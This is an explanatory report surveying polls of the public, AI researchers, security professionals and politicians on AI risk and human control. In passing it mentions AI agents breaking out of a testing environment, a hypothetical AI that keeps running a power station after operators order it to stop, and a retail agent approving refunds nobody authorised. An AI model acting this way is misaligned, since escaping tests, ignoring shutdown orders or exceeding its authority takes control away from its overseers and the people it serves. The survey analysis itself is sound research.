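The resulting bias can run in opposite directions for different questions. Pew found that in many countries, people who had heard a lot about AI were more optimistic about it. In Germany, 26% of them were mainly concerned, compared with 41% of those who had heard little or nothing. But in about half of the countries, people who had heard a lot were also more likely to expect job losses. A panel with too many of them would therefore make a country look more optimistic about AI in general, and more pessimistic about jobs, than it is. Nobody knows which way it would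 skew answers to a question about control.

### What "control" means in another language

Translation can make polls hard to compare between countries. The obvious French translation of "under human control" is *sous contrôle humain*, but *contrôle* can also mean an inspection, such as a ticket check on a train. Some French respondents who say AI should stay *sous contrôle humain* may want a person to check its work from time to time, which is a weaker demand than keeping the power to shut it down. If more people agreed in France than in Britain, the French might be more worried, or they might have agreed to something milder. *Perdre le contrôle* ("to lose control") is safer because it has the same meaning as the English phrase, as in losing control of a car.

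Pollsters often check a translation by having a second person translate it back into the original language. That check would miss the problem here, because *contrôle humain* would be translated back as "human control".

"Autonomy" is even harder to translate. In French, *autonomie* is also the everyday word for a phone's battery life, and in Spain *autonomía* may bring regional self-government to mind. Even in English, "autonomous" usually describes the machine in discussions of AI, so people could think a question about "more autonomy" is about robots that act alone.

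Even with a perfect translation, people might understand autonomy differently. A woman who expects to choose a career with her parents may not feel that a chatbot's advice reduces her autonomy, while one who expects to choose alone might.

Asking about a concrete case would reduce such differences. A pollster could describe an AI that runs a power station and keeps going after its operators order it to stop, then ask how likely such an event is in the next 20 years. To check whether people in different countries use the answer scale the same way, the pollster could have everyone rate how much control the operators have in a few fixed examples. If Japanese respondents rated the operators' control lower than Brazilians did in the same examples, researchers could adjust for that when comparing the two countries' fears.

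## What do AI researchers and technology experts expect?

Experts are more hopeful about AI than the public is, but they aren't clearly more confident that people will stay in control of it. This is hard to judge partly because researchers use the word "expert" for quite different people. Elon University invites people who study or write about digital life, Pew looked for speakers at AI conferences, and other surveys went to people who had written technical papers.

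### Who will control everyday decisions?

Between 29 June and 8 August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, Anderson and Rainie asked experts whether AI systems in 2035 would "be designed to allow humans to easily be in control" of most of the technology-aided decisions that matter in their lives. Elon University and Pew ran the canvass together, inviting entrepreneurs, officials, academics, activists and others from a database of experts. Of the 540 who responded, 56% said no and 44% said yes.

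The question is about design, so someone who answers "no" isn't necessarily predicting that machines will escape all human control. J. Nathan Matias, who leads a technology lab at Cornell University, wrote that by 2035 people would be asking which humans are in control.

Many of the experts who said no thought the companies and governments behind these systems have little reason to give users control. Christopher Savage, a lawyer, expected most AI products to come from organisations with an interest in steering people's decisions. Others blamed users' love of convenience. Paul Jones, an information scientist, pointed out that people can override a search engine's default settings but almost never do. A third argument was that AI is too complex, costly and fast-changing for ordinary users to direct, since even its makers can't always explain what it does.

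Those who said yes often argued that people have always used laws, design standards and new habits to adapt their tools until most people benefit. Marc Rotenberg, who heads an AI policy center, expected governments to shut down systems that fail high standards of human oversight. Some thought companies would protect users' control to keep their customers. Jon Lebkowsky, a digital strategist, believed that people who build AI understand how hard it is to replace human judgment, so decisions about life and health would stay with humans.

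The two sides disagree mainly about whether companies lose money when they take control away from users. They would if customers noticed and left, but Jones's example suggests that many customers don't notice, or don't mind enough to change a setting. This weakens the market argument more than the legal one. Jeremy Foote, a social scientist, offered another reason for optimism, saying that human agency is deeply involved in algorithms because they carry out their designers' goals. However, the question was about the agency of people other than the designers.

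In early 2025, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center asked experts how AI would change various human capacities by 2035, and six months later it asked American adults the same questions. The two groups were about equally worried about human agency (the ability to act independently), deep thinking and mental well-being. The public was more pessimistic about decision-making, creativity and curiosity, while experts were somewhat more pessimistic about trust in shared values. The center warned that six months of AI news might explain some of the differences, and a larger share of the public than of the experts gave no opinion.

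The newest canvass, *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026), asked how well people will cope with AI. It invited more than 4,000 experts between 26 December 2025 and 12 February 2026, and 386 answered at least one question. Of these, 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and key institutions within ten years. Asked to imagine that time, 56% thought AI would "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all human activities and decisions, and another 24% thought it would do so for nearly half.

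Those three verbs cover very different situations. A weather app influences the decision to take an umbrella, but few people would call that a loss of autonomy. An expert who expects AI to influence nearly every decision but control none would have given the same answer as one who expects AI to control nearly all of them, so the 56% can't be read as a forecast that people will lose control.

In their written answers, the experts worried most about the loss of human agency. They described AI that narrows people's options in hiring, loans, legal matters and healthcare and leaves them no real way to contest the result. About half thought people would be somewhat or very resilient, and 45% thought only a little or not at all. Many added that most people would accept AI's influence passively and so feel no need for resilience. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, disagreed with this pessimism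 and predicted "our finest moment".

Anderson and Rainie used language models to help identify the themes in these essays. Of the 197 essayists who answered a question about whether they had used a language model in writing their response, 26% said they had, at least somewhat.

### What Pew found when it asked both groups

Pew's comparison of experts with the public has a stronger public sample than any of the canvasses. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports on 5,410 US adults from Pew's randomly recruited panel, who answered between 12 and 18 August 2024. Pew found experts by listing authors and presenters from 21 AI conferences held in 2023 and 2024, on subjects from engineering to business and ethics, and searching for their email addresses. Between 14 August and 31 October 2024, it received responses from 1,013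 people who confirmed that they lived in the United States and worked on AI. Pew couldn't weight the experts' answers because nobody knows the make-up of the whole profession, so it presents them as the views of only those who replied.

| | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive impact on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
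| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| Very worried about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Very worried about bias in AI decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Very worried about people getting inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in my life | 57% | 55% |

*"Very worried" combines "extremely" and "very" concerned.*

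AI experts and the public differed greatly on whether AI will turn out well, but their views on control, bias and false information were nearly the same. Majorities of both groups also worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

People who understand AI want more control over it as often as people who don't. Understanding how a recommendation system works doesn't let a researcher change the one on her phone, and a machine learning professor applying for a mortgage is in the same position as any other applicant. An expert may even want more control because she knows what the software could let her change. The question was about people's own lives, not about whether humanity will lose control of AI.

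### How likely is extinction or "severe disempowerment"?

AI Impacts, a research group with an interest in extreme risks, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. The survey's most quoted question asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

This wording combines extinction with survival without power, which matter differently for autonomy. A researcher who gives extinction a 1% chance and survival without power a 9% chance would answer 10%, and so would one who assigns the full 10% to extinction. The wording also covers both misuse and loss of control.

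AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences for its 2023 round, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Only some of them saw this version of the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which borrowed the wording, reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 who answered it.

AI Impacts sent out the newest round of its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports a median estimate of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

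Alarm probably didn't rise sharply, even though the median doubled in about a year. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a small share of respondents switch between them. In the combined results, only 51% of respondents answered 10% or more, so if a few dozen of them had answered 5% instead, the median would have been below 10%. The mean, which doesn't jump in this way, rose by only about two points.

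Many AI researchers who expect AI to turn out well still see some chance of disaster. The peer-reviewed version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 68% of respondents to the 2023 survey thought good outcomes from AI that outperforms humans were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. About a third of all respondents therefore held both views.

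They also disagreed about what to do. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 round, AI Impacts asked researchers what global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. Equal shares chose a faster pace and a slower one (34% each), and 29% chose the current pace. They agreed more about AI safety research, which 72% wanted to increase.

AI Impacts sent the 2024 survey to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses, a rate of about 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The roughly 760 researchers who gave a chance of at least 10% make up about 4% of those invited. For the 2023 round, AI Impacts checked whether certain groups had been more likely to take part and found that most had responded at similar rates. This eases concern about bias from traits like where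 people work, but it doesn't show what nonrespondents think about extinction.

Staff at the companies building the most advanced AI are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less in the venues that AI Impacts searched.

### The case against asking for probabilities

In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London criticise the AI Impacts question. They argue that it treats researchers as if they had a special ability to foresee the future, when scientists may understand how a system works without knowing much about what societies will do with it. They also argue that the question hides how uncertain and divided researchers are, and that it gives those who see the danger differently no way to say so.

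Other results from AI Impacts support part of this criticism. In the 2024 round, researchers on average put an even chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about automating every *occupation*, the date was 2098. The two questions describe nearly the same achievement, and the organisers couldn't fully explain the 56-year gap. If wording can move a forecast that much, the 10% figure is too unreliable to treat as a measurement of the danger.

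But the complaint about hidden disagreement seems overstated. A survey shows a good deal of disagreement when it reports how many people answered above 25% and how many optimists fear catastrophe. Journalists and campaigners leave out most of it later, when they quote only the median. Katja Grace, who led all four AI Impacts surveys, thinks critics have underrated the method's robustness, partly because the group's earlier descriptions of it were too brief.

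Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues emailed survey invitations to 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a popular preprint website since 2020. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed answers from 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited, a smaller share than AI Impacts achieved.

Respondents were asked to describe, in their own words, the one thing that worried them most about AI. A researcher then assigned up to three themes to each of 3,718 answers. The table shows the themes closest to autonomy, along with malicious use, the most common worry.

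| Theme | What it covers | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional harm by criminals and others | 10.6% |
| Alignment and control | Keeping AI in line with human values and under control | 4.0% |
| Power concentration | A few companies or people controlling AI | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI | 3.4% |
| Overuse | Relying on AI too much or using it needlessly | 3.3% |
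| Uncritical use | Trusting AI blindly | 3.0% |
| Deskilling | Losing skills and critical thinking | 2.3% |
| Human in the loop | AI deciding without human oversight | 1.9% |
| Manipulation | Using AI to influence or control people | 1.9% |
| Disempowerment | Losing agency or meaning through automation | 1.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues stress that only 3% of researchers put existential risk first, and call this a corrective to talk of speculative dangers. The figure depends on how they categorized the answers. An answer saying that AI would gradually take power away from humanity might have been counted under disempowerment, and one expressing fear of unaligned AI under alignment and control. Together with existential risk, these themes account for up to 8.4% of answers (less if some answers fell under more than one), which is still a small minority. The everyday threats to autonomy, from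 overuse to manipulation, add up to as much as 12.4%, although none is common on its own.

Like the polls that asked voters for their top issues, this question doesn't record people's other worries. Portfolio points out that the 3% therefore doesn't refute the AI Impacts results.

The two surveys broadly agree when researchers rate many dangers at once. AI Impacts asked how concerning various scenarios were over the next 30 years, and 83% of respondents had substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information, 77% about large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and around 70% about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. For powerful AI with badly set goals, the figure was 46%. Most researchers, then, are more concerned about people using AI against each other than about AI acting by itself, though many still give the latter a higher probability than they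 would accept for a plane crash.

Experts in another study chose similar priorities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a Delphi study with 272 participants. In this method, experts typically answer in several rounds and can revise their views. Participants could each pick three of 24 risks as their top concerns for 2025–2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first (26.8%), followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%). Random picks would have given each risk 12.5%, so the experts agreed to some extent but were far from a consensus.

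Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among those concerns, but 20th when experts rated how severe each harm would be. One explanation in the study is that the severity scale missed something the experts cared about. Lost independence might be an example, because a person who can no longer plan a budget without a chatbot may be no poorer or sicker than before.

O'Donovan and colleagues expected researchers to differ markedly from the public, and they did differ in how they saw AI's benefits. 87% of researchers thought the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a 2023 government survey. Only 9% of researchers thought the risks were greater, compared with 28% of the public. But both groups chose the same top three harms from a list of possible ones: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The next most common choice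 was worse customer service for the public and less contact between people for researchers.

The researchers came from 92 countries, while the public sample came only from Britain, and the surveys were a year apart. However, O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers based in Britain answered much like the rest. Researchers cared less than the British public about AI systems being able to explain their decisions. Such explanations matter to anyone who wants to contest a refused loan.

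### Seventy-one scenarios

People may disagree about AI because they expect different things to happen, or because they judge the same thing differently. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) at RWTH Aachen University tried to separate these causes in *Misalignments in AI Perception*. They wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do, from "creates many jobs" to "considers humans as a threat". To avoid tiring participants, they showed a random 15 to each of 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts.

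Participants used six-point scales to rate how likely each statement was to come true within ten years, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and how positive or negative they would find it overall. The researchers also asked about the risk to society, but dropped that question from the analysis because the answers were so similar to those about personal risk. That similarity is a concern for a study of autonomy, because a surveillance system can harm society without harming a particular person. Respondents may have been reporting a general feeling about each statement instead of considering who would be harmed.

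On average, experts thought the scenarios were more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did, and viewed them more favourably. Perceived risk counted about half as much as perceived benefit in the public's overall judgement, and about a third as much in the experts'.

Suppose everyone thinks a hospital's new AI adds one point of benefit and two points of risk. A typical member of the public gives a point of risk half the weight of a point of benefit, so the two cancel out (1 − 2 × ½ = 0). A typical expert gives it a third of the weight, so the result is still positive (1 − 2 × ⅓ ≈ 0.33), and the risk would have to reach three points to cancel the benefit. Because they already agree on the facts, giving the public more information wouldn't end their disagreement.

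The results are less reliable for any particular scenario. Each of the 119 experts rated 15 statements, so a statement received about 25 expert ratings on average, compared with about 235 from the public. About 25 ratings are too few to say with much confidence how experts feel about AI that sees humans as a threat.

### Are experts calmer because they know more?

Experts think AI is more powerful than the public does, so their knowledge is not a good explanation for why they might be calmer. Experts rated Brauner and colleagues' scenarios as more likely than the public did, and 62% of Pew's experts expected AI to reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. Portfolio describes a panel of forecasters in which experts predicted more progress than the public did on 71% of questions. If experts are calm, it must be because they expect people to benefit from powerful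 AI or to keep it under control. Expertise in building AI is only partly relevant to judging either.

Experts who presumably know similar amounts also disagree with each other. Among those McClain and colleagues surveyed, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive impact on the country. Men and women may work on different parts of the subject, and a woman who studies bias in hiring software may know things that a man who designs chips doesn't. If so, experts' views depend on what they know as well as how much, and knowing more doesn't simply make them calmer. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 5% of researchers who believed that artificial general intelligence was inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't believe it.

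Self-interest fits some of the results better. Three-quarters of Pew's experts expected AI to benefit them personally, about three times the share of the public. People who work in companies were less likely than academics to distrust companies' handling of AI (39% against 60%), and O'Donovan and colleagues found that industry researchers were more likely to think the public worries too much. Company staff might instead have good reasons for confidence that outsiders can't see. People who gain from AI also don't necessarily approve of it. Among women in Pew's expert survey, 64% expected to benefit personally but 36% expected a positive impact on the country, so at least 28% expected the first without the second.

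People who warn about AI can have a stake too. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* covers interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research published with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Many of the interviewees worked on safety, a job that depends on people believing there is a danger. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, invited viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her, though being paid by an AI company evidently doesn't stop employees from voicing alarm.

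Researchers may also have liked AI before they began working on it. People who find the technology sinister are unlikely to make a career of it, so the profession might be more optimistic than the public even if learning about AI and earning money from it changed no one's mind.

Answers to questions about control and catastrophe depend heavily on who is asked. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the audience at the Harvard event gave a median answer of around 50% to a version of AI Impacts' question, ten times the researchers' median in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend an event about existential risk, and the wording and date also differed somewhat. Similarly, Elon's canvasses reach many people who study technology's effects on society, and those experts are about as worried about human agency as the public is.

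Sampling can't explain the whole gap between experts and the public, though. Judging from Pew's figures, only about a quarter of its experts were women. With equal numbers of men and women, the share of experts expecting a positive impact would fall from 56% to about 50%, still nearly three times the public's 17%. Female experts were also three times as likely to expect a positive impact as women in the general population (36% against 12%). People who are drawn to AI and rewarded for working on it are probably more hopeful about its benefits. It is much less certain that they are calm about losing control, because they appear so in only some samples.

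Pew, AI Impacts and O'Donovan and colleagues all collected their answers in 2024, long before OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environment. There is little evidence since then. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on an online survey of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews, run from 1 to 9 October 2026. Almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same survey, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop it. That majority is well above the 34% who preferred a slower pace in AI Impacts' 2024 survey, but the questions differed and each person in the Cybernews sample counts for about a percentage point.

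In the same survey, 30% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Still, nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long term. Most thought the main risks were how people might use AI and how it might affect society. Similarly, the American adults Quinnipiac polled a week earlier feared human misuse more than autonomous agents.

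## What do officials, security professionals and business leaders think?

Officials can write binding rules for AI, and military and intelligence staff decide how far to rely on it in a crisis. Pollsters find such people hard to reach, but *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports how 111 American security professionals answered more than 70 questions about AI, including how likely it is to escape human control.

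### Who took the security survey

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, ran the survey. It sent 350 invitations, finding people through its professional networks and by asking participants to suggest others. The 111 people who finished between 30 April and 15 July 2026 could each claim $150 for 30 to 50 minutes' work. Sixteen of them answered in an interview and the rest online.

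About 87% worked or had worked for the US government. Of these, 47% had served in the Defense Department, 36% in the State Department and 21% in an intelligence agency. Their median time in government was ten years, and some had been under secretaries or generals. They were also unusually involved with AI, since 85% dealt with its risks and opportunities as part of their job.

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the call to prohibit superintelligence, supported the survey. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a press release from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), the Future of Life Institute's head of AI and national security said the results should be a "wake up call" for policymakers. However, two of the survey's four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions. IST also published results that don't help the campaign,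 including that most respondents put the chance of AI causing human extinction within 50 years below 1%.

The survey closed before the summer's incidents with AI agents became public. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the lead author, said she was sure the incidents would have influenced the results.

### How likely did they think a loss of control was?

IST asked when AI would match human knowledge and intelligence in all fields. The median best guess was 2032, and 80% expected it by 2035. The median date for AI that significantly surpasses humans in all fields was 2038, but 20 respondents said this would never happen. If IST left those 20 out of the median, including them would make the date later. A few respondents rejected the categories, and one wrote that they were not "useful constructs to inform policy".

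These dates are rough, and people with long careers in threat assessment evidently also find it hard to express uncertainty in numbers. Each respondent gave the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of the event, which should have been in chronological order. The years were out of order for 17 respondents and exactly reversed for another two.

Respondents then estimated the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median estimate was 33%, and 87% of respondents put the probability at 10% or higher. Estimates varied widely, with at least a quarter of respondents answering 15% or lower and at least a quarter answering 75% or higher.

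IST's publicity misreports this result. The press release states that 33% of respondents expected a loss of control, but 33% was the median probability respondents gave. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Tkeshelashvili telling the launch audience that respondents were "very confident" AI would operate outside human control within ten years. In fact, at least half of them put the chance at 33% or less, so they thought it would probably not happen.

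It is also unclear how severe an event respondents had in mind. The report refers only to AI operating outside human control, while the Institute for Security and Technology's web page for *AI and the Future of National Security* adds "with no way to regain it". A median of 33% is alarming if respondents read those extra words, but without them, some may have been thinking of a temporary loss of control, such as a program that someone stops after a weekend.

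In answer to a separate question, only 26% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Most respondents must therefore have thought that AI could well escape human control without killing that many people, or that people would regain control first. The question didn't specify how AI would cause the catastrophe, so it covered misuse, this group's greatest worry, as well as loss of control.

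IST reports that 61% of respondents rated the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues got this figure by comparing each person's estimate of the risk with the highest risk that person thought society should accept in exchange for the benefits of leading in AI. Only 56 people gave a concrete answer to both questions, so the 61% is about 34 people, or 31% of the full sample. It also includes the 16% whose two answers fell in the same range, such as 1% to 5%. Someone in that group might estimate a 2% risk and accept 4%. About 25 of the 56 people, or 45%, clearly thought the risk was too high.

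The press release attributes this to "a majority of national security experts", and the report's foreword attributes it to a majority of respondents. Neither is correct, because nearly half the sample didn't give two answers that IST could compare. Many had a good reason, as 24% said they were too uncertain to name an acceptable level of risk.

### What would they keep in human hands?

When respondents ranked the threats that AI poses to US national security, 72% put misuse by adversaries in their top three and 51% included automated disinformation. Humans gradually ceding agency to AI tied for third with security flaws in AI systems, at 39% each. That is a large share for such an undramatic danger on a list that includes biological weapons. One respondent worried about "what human skills atrophied" as people outsourced more work to AI.

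Bengio and colleagues call gradual loss of agency "passive loss of control", and soldiers could experience a fast version of it. The top military concern, which 62% placed in their top three, was that AI would speed up operations until human commanders could no longer keep up. Commanders would then be in charge only formally.

Respondents also chose which uses of AI they would prohibit in order to prevent escalation or large-scale harm.

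| Proposed limit | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| Humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| AI must not control nuclear command systems by itself | 89% |
| AI must not start military action that could lead to conflict between states | 70% |
| AI must not conduct cyber operations by itself | 67% |
| AI must not escalate operations by itself | 65% |
| AI must not use lethal force without human authorisation | 56% |
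| No use of AI in mass surveillance | 52% |

Support is lowest for the limits that would constrain everyday military and intelligence work. The US government already keeps AI out of nuclear launch decisions, so a ban there would change little, but a ban on lethal autonomous weapons could put American drones at a disadvantage against faster ones. Nearly half of this group, mostly current and former officials, did not choose to prohibit AI in mass surveillance.

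Of the 42 respondents who answered questions about nuclear weapons, 62% ranked automation bias under time pressure among the top three risks. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. A president with a few minutes to respond to a warning from an AI system would make the decision himself, as 96% of respondents wanted, but might have no way to check the warning.

Respondents were less united on the pace of AI development, with 38% wanting to balance speed and safety, 32% leaning towards safety and 29% towards speed. The report's foreword describes this as a tilt towards caution, though the gap between the last two groups is about three people. Only 10% would give priority to AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous, the kind most relevant to loss of control.

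Respondents split evenly on whether reliable warning signs would precede human-level AI, with 39% confident and 39% sceptical. Of the 42 people who answered the cybersecurity questions, none was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its limits online, and 48% thought this would depend entirely on how people had built and set up the system.

### What can 111 volunteers show?

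According to IST's methods chapter, the sample may overrepresent people who see AI as an important policy issue. The foreword claims that the sample size ensured respondents were not "overly biased in either direction", but sample size has no effect on who chooses to answer.

About 97 respondents put the chance of losing control at 10% or higher, but 239 of the people invited did not complete the survey. The share of all invitees who hold that view could be anywhere from 28%, if every nonrespondent would have given a lower figure, to 96%, if they would all have given at least 10%. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey can't show where in that range the true share falls. IST also did not select the invitees at random from among security professionals.

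A sample like this still shows that dozens of people with government experience take the loss of control seriously, so an official who dismisses the idea as science fiction disagrees with some well-informed colleagues. The rankings also show how this group weighed one risk against another, as when respondents put misuse above ceding agency. However, IST showed everyone the options in the same order, which may have favoured those near the top.

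In their written answers, several respondents said the government lacked the expertise to test AI for itself and had to rely on what companies claimed. If so, officials' fears and reassurances may partly come from the companies they are supposed to oversee.

### Local officials

A better sample exists for local government, but the survey questions had less to do with control. *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and another 504 in 2023. The officials were randomly sampled from counties, towns and cities with more than 1,000 residents, though those who replied may differ from those who didn't.

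Across both survey years, 83% of officials expected AI to increase surveillance between 2025 and 2050, 69% expected it to increase misinformation, 64% to make data less secure, 59% to deepen political polarisation and 53% to weaken American democracy. But 62% also expected more innovation, and 51% expected better transport and infrastructure.

The 17 effects on the list concerned jobs, incomes, health, war and other matters that local and national governments deal with. None was about people losing control of AI, or about whether they would still make their own decisions. Some of the effects bear on autonomy, but a town that used AI to track its residents, for example, would be misusing AI rather than losing control of it.

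An official who expects more surveillance doesn't necessarily object to it, and some, such as a sheriff, might welcome it. More officials opposed a ban on facial recognition by police than supported one.

Most officials supported limits on letting AI make decisions about people. Stricter requirements for AI in judicial decisions had 55% support, and checks for bias in hiring software had 52%. The policy closest to the question of control, regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair, had 72%. To keep the survey short, each official saw only five of the 15 policies, so each result is based on roughly 340 people.

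Officials' support for government regulation of AI in general rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023. Among Republicans it rose from 43% to 68%, and among Democrats from 75% to 84%. Their expectations about the individual effects didn't change significantly in that time, so they may have come to want regulation because AI seemed closer, not because they thought it any more harmful. But the share who thought AI's overall impact up to 2100 would be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

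Just over half of these officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years.

### Members of Congress and business executives

National legislators have been studied less than the public or AI researchers. In January 2025, Hatz and colleagues, who had surveyed local officials, knew of only one earlier survey of American policymakers' opinions on AI. That survey also covered local officials, and asked 690 of them about particular uses, such as self-driving vehicles and autonomous surgery.

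IST's sample included about 16 people who had worked in Congress as members or staff, or in a support agency. Its report combines their answers with everyone else's, and 16 people would be too few to represent Congress anyway.

Researchers have surveyed business leaders more often, but usually about business. According to Hatz and colleagues' review, surveyed executives, entrepreneurs and academics tend to be optimistic about efficiency, profits and research. Their main worries include misinformation, inaccuracy and cybersecurity.

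Such a list can hide a concern about control. Suppose a retailer's AI agent approves refunds that no manager authorised. The chief executive might tick "inaccuracy" on a questionnaire, while Stix and colleagues might call the same event a deviation, at the mild end of their scale of lost control. She would also have little reason to consider whether customers or staff were losing their say in decisions, unless the questionnaire raised it. The corporate documents that *Unmitigated?* examines mention human agency, but companies write them partly for investors and regulators, so they are weak evidence of what executives believe.

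### What politicians say in public

Politicians leave a public record even when they don't answer surveys. On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent on the left, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. The bill is meant to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control", according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders' office. It would also direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

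Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as either any system able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by undermining the US government, or any system that matches or exceeds human abilities across "a broad range" of tasks. The second definition is much easier to meet than one that requires outperforming people at nearly everything, and on a loose reading some existing systems might already meet it.

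Steve Bannon, President Trump's former adviser, also wants federal action, though milder. In May he and more than 60 other Trump allies urged the president to test and approve the most powerful models before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). By August, PYMNTS reported, he was calling for at least a basic regulatory framework on national-security grounds.

Sanders and Bannon have similar complaints about who controls AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders objects to leaving humanity's future to a few "Big Tech oligarchs". The letter that Bannon signed warned that "unelected elites" could have undue control over AI, according to Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026). Both men therefore fear that other people will use AI to take decisions away from the public, and Sanders also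 fears the machines themselves. A voter could support either of them without believing that AI will ever act on its own.

Trump rejects a slowdown in AI, mainly citing competition from China. In May, when Bannon's group wrote to him, most of the White House believed that light regulation would win the AI race. That month Fortune (2026) reported that technology billionaires had persuaded the president to back off an executive order on AI. But his administration was less opposed to controls than its rhetoric suggested, since it was still running what the magazine called "a kind of ad hoc licensing process" for advanced models.

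Sam Liccardo, a House Democrat, makes the same argument about China as Republicans. He wrote in *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation* (2026) that slowing down would let China write the rules for the next century. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, made a similar case against the Sanders–Casar bill in *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation and Competitiveness* (2026), adding that an American ban would not eliminate the underlying risks. This objection is serious if other countries would carry on, and it explains why the bill's sponsors also want international agreements.

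Congress, like IST's respondents, agrees more easily on nuclear weapons. In July the Senate Armed Services Committee approved language that would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee left out a proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting.

### Why a public position may not match a private belief

A politician's stance on regulation doesn't show how dangerous he thinks AI is. Someone who puts the chance of losing control of AI at 20% might still oppose a pause because he thinks China would ignore it and build the same systems with fewer precautions. Another might put the chance at 1% and support a ban because he distrusts technology companies.

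Politicians also have reasons to say things they don't fully believe. Liccardo wrote in February that his colleagues were eager to calm voters' fears about AI before the midterm elections. A senator might ask for a permanent ban hoping to get a temporary pause. A president who has promised to win the AI race may find it awkward to admit that he is afraid of the technology.

Serving officials usually have to defend their department's policy. In January 2026 the Pentagon's AI strategy stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (AI that does not reliably follow human intentions). In IST's confidential survey, only 2% of respondents wanted to strongly prioritise speed over safety. Nearly half of the respondents with government experience had served in the Defense Department. Some respondents may hold views they couldn't express at work. But many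 had left government, and the people who helped write the strategy may not have taken part, so the survey and the strategy could simply reflect the views of different people.

The Institute for Security and Technology sees a similar gap over regulation. It says respondents strongly agreed in private that mandatory rules were necessary, but that this had not led to broad public calls for them. Its evidence for that agreement is weaker than this suggests, because it comes from the 42 people who answered the cybersecurity questions, 93% of whom endorsed some form of standard for cyber risks. Only 26% chose mandatory federal requirements across all sectors, while the others preferred rules for particular sectors or a mixture.

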